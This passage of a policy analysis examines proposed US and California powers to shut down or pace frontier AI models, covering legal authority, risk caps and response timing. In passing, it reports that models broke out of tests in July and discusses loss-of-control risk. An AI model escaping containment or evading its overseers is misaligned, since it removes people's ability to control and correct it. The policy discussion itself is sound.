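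The Legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, nine days after OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 and before Newsom had issued his order. The new Legislature convenes on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office on 4 January. He could call a special session, whose laws take effect on the 91st day after it ends, even without a two-thirds vote. A law passed that way could take effect nine months sooner than one passed in the regular session, but legislators would have less than four weeks to agree on a shutdown power if Newsom were to sign it. His successor could also call a special session, or drop the recommendations.

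California's Attorney General could sue OpenAI under existing law without waiting for the legislature, and he had done so by the time new legislators took their seats.

Congress has done less. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and have a committee amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That month Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress, since the elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

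The federal bill could also interfere with California's plans. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties but doesn't mention emergency shutdowns. California could then gain the power to shut down a model but be unable to require the reports it would use to decide when to do so. The state's Attorney General could ask for the federal reports, which would partly make up for this.

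### Whether the government could slow AI now

In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to pace AI development, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to do it within the United States:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones.
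- **Minimum allocations.** At least 70% of computing power might go to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes. At most 5% would be left for making models more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, perhaps at 1% a month.

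The group wants safety research to be published because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. A company that used its safety allocation to make models more capable would then have to share the results with competitors.

The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. In the group's example, there are three frontier companies, and getting from the automated coder to top-expert AI would take 18 months at full speed. If each company ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total would be about 42%, close to the group's target of 40%. But pacing is meant to lengthen this period. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total near 40% would require a monthly cap of about 0.6%.

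The group says the government could require pacing today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". The claim is technically plausible for the pause, since an auditor inside a company could see whether it was still training models, but it is much weaker legally.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that no existing statute mentions training runs or the allocation of computing power. The commenter considered two emergency laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. The Act also requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the President direct materials and facilities towards national defence. The commenter sees it as a tool for increasing production, not limiting it. During the Korean War,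 however, officials used it to limit how much steel, copper and aluminium went into consumer goods, so a restriction would have some precedent.

According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it would be a poor basis for telling a company how to divide its computing power.

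The AI Futures Project concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. The reader's estimate of four to six years for a new statute and its rules is reasonable for ordinary legislation but too pessimistic for a crisis, as the 2008 bank rescue showed.

Section 8 would authorize a pause, but only for one model developer at a time. Keeping one company under an order for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Passing the bill could therefore make long-term pacing harder, unless Congress also passed a separate pacing law.

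### Misuse of the power

An order under Section 8 names a company, so a hostile administration could use one to punish a developer it disliked. If the best downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier, a 45-day order could erase more than a third of the leading company's lead over them. The AI Futures Project thinks its risk limit, which it considers the best of its four options if done well, is open to the same abuse. Compute allocations would apply to every frontier company equally, but a risk limit would depend on an assessor's judgement, and nobody could prove that judgement was biased.

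The bill's wording adds to this danger. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so a Secretary could argue that one is present today even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but it could not rule until there was a final order.

The Secretary of Commerce is at least as likely to underuse these powers as to overuse them. The bill does not require the Secretary to act, and the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business. Shutting down a leading model would anger its customers immediately, while nobody could be sure what disaster the order had prevented.

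### Fitting the rules to the last incident

Subramanyam's containment rules would deal with models that break out of tests, as happened in July, but would do little about a model that stays contained and helps someone make a pathogen. A power based on the size of the danger avoids this gap because it doesn't depend on how the harm comes about. Section 8, though, covers only help with weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, and loss of control, so an official could not use it against other dangers.

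Waiting for an incident also assumes there will be enough time to respond afterwards. Suppose a disaster follows a visible warning by an average of *T* days and is equally likely on each day until it happens. The chance that a response taking *t* days arrives in time is then e^(−t/T).

| Response to the warning | Average gap of 1 year | Average gap of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing emergency power, used within 14 days | 96% | 99% |
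| California special session, 254 days | 50% | 87% |
| Ordinary California law, 529 days | 23% | 75% |

A legislature can usually wait for a warning and still act in time if the gap that follows is long, which weakens the case for giving an official such broad powers now. If the gap is short, a power that already exists helps far more than a legislature that acts quickly. The figures overstate how well every response would work, because they assume that the warning is public and that officials act on it.

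There may also be no warning. The AI Futures Project argues that evaluating risk after the event doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help against a first incident of that kind, because its emergency orders require an incident to have already occurred. Section 8 would allow an order beforehand, but the Secretary would have to stop a leading company's model without a disaster to justify the decision. The evidence might resemble METR's findings at Anthropic, many of which had several plausible interpretations.
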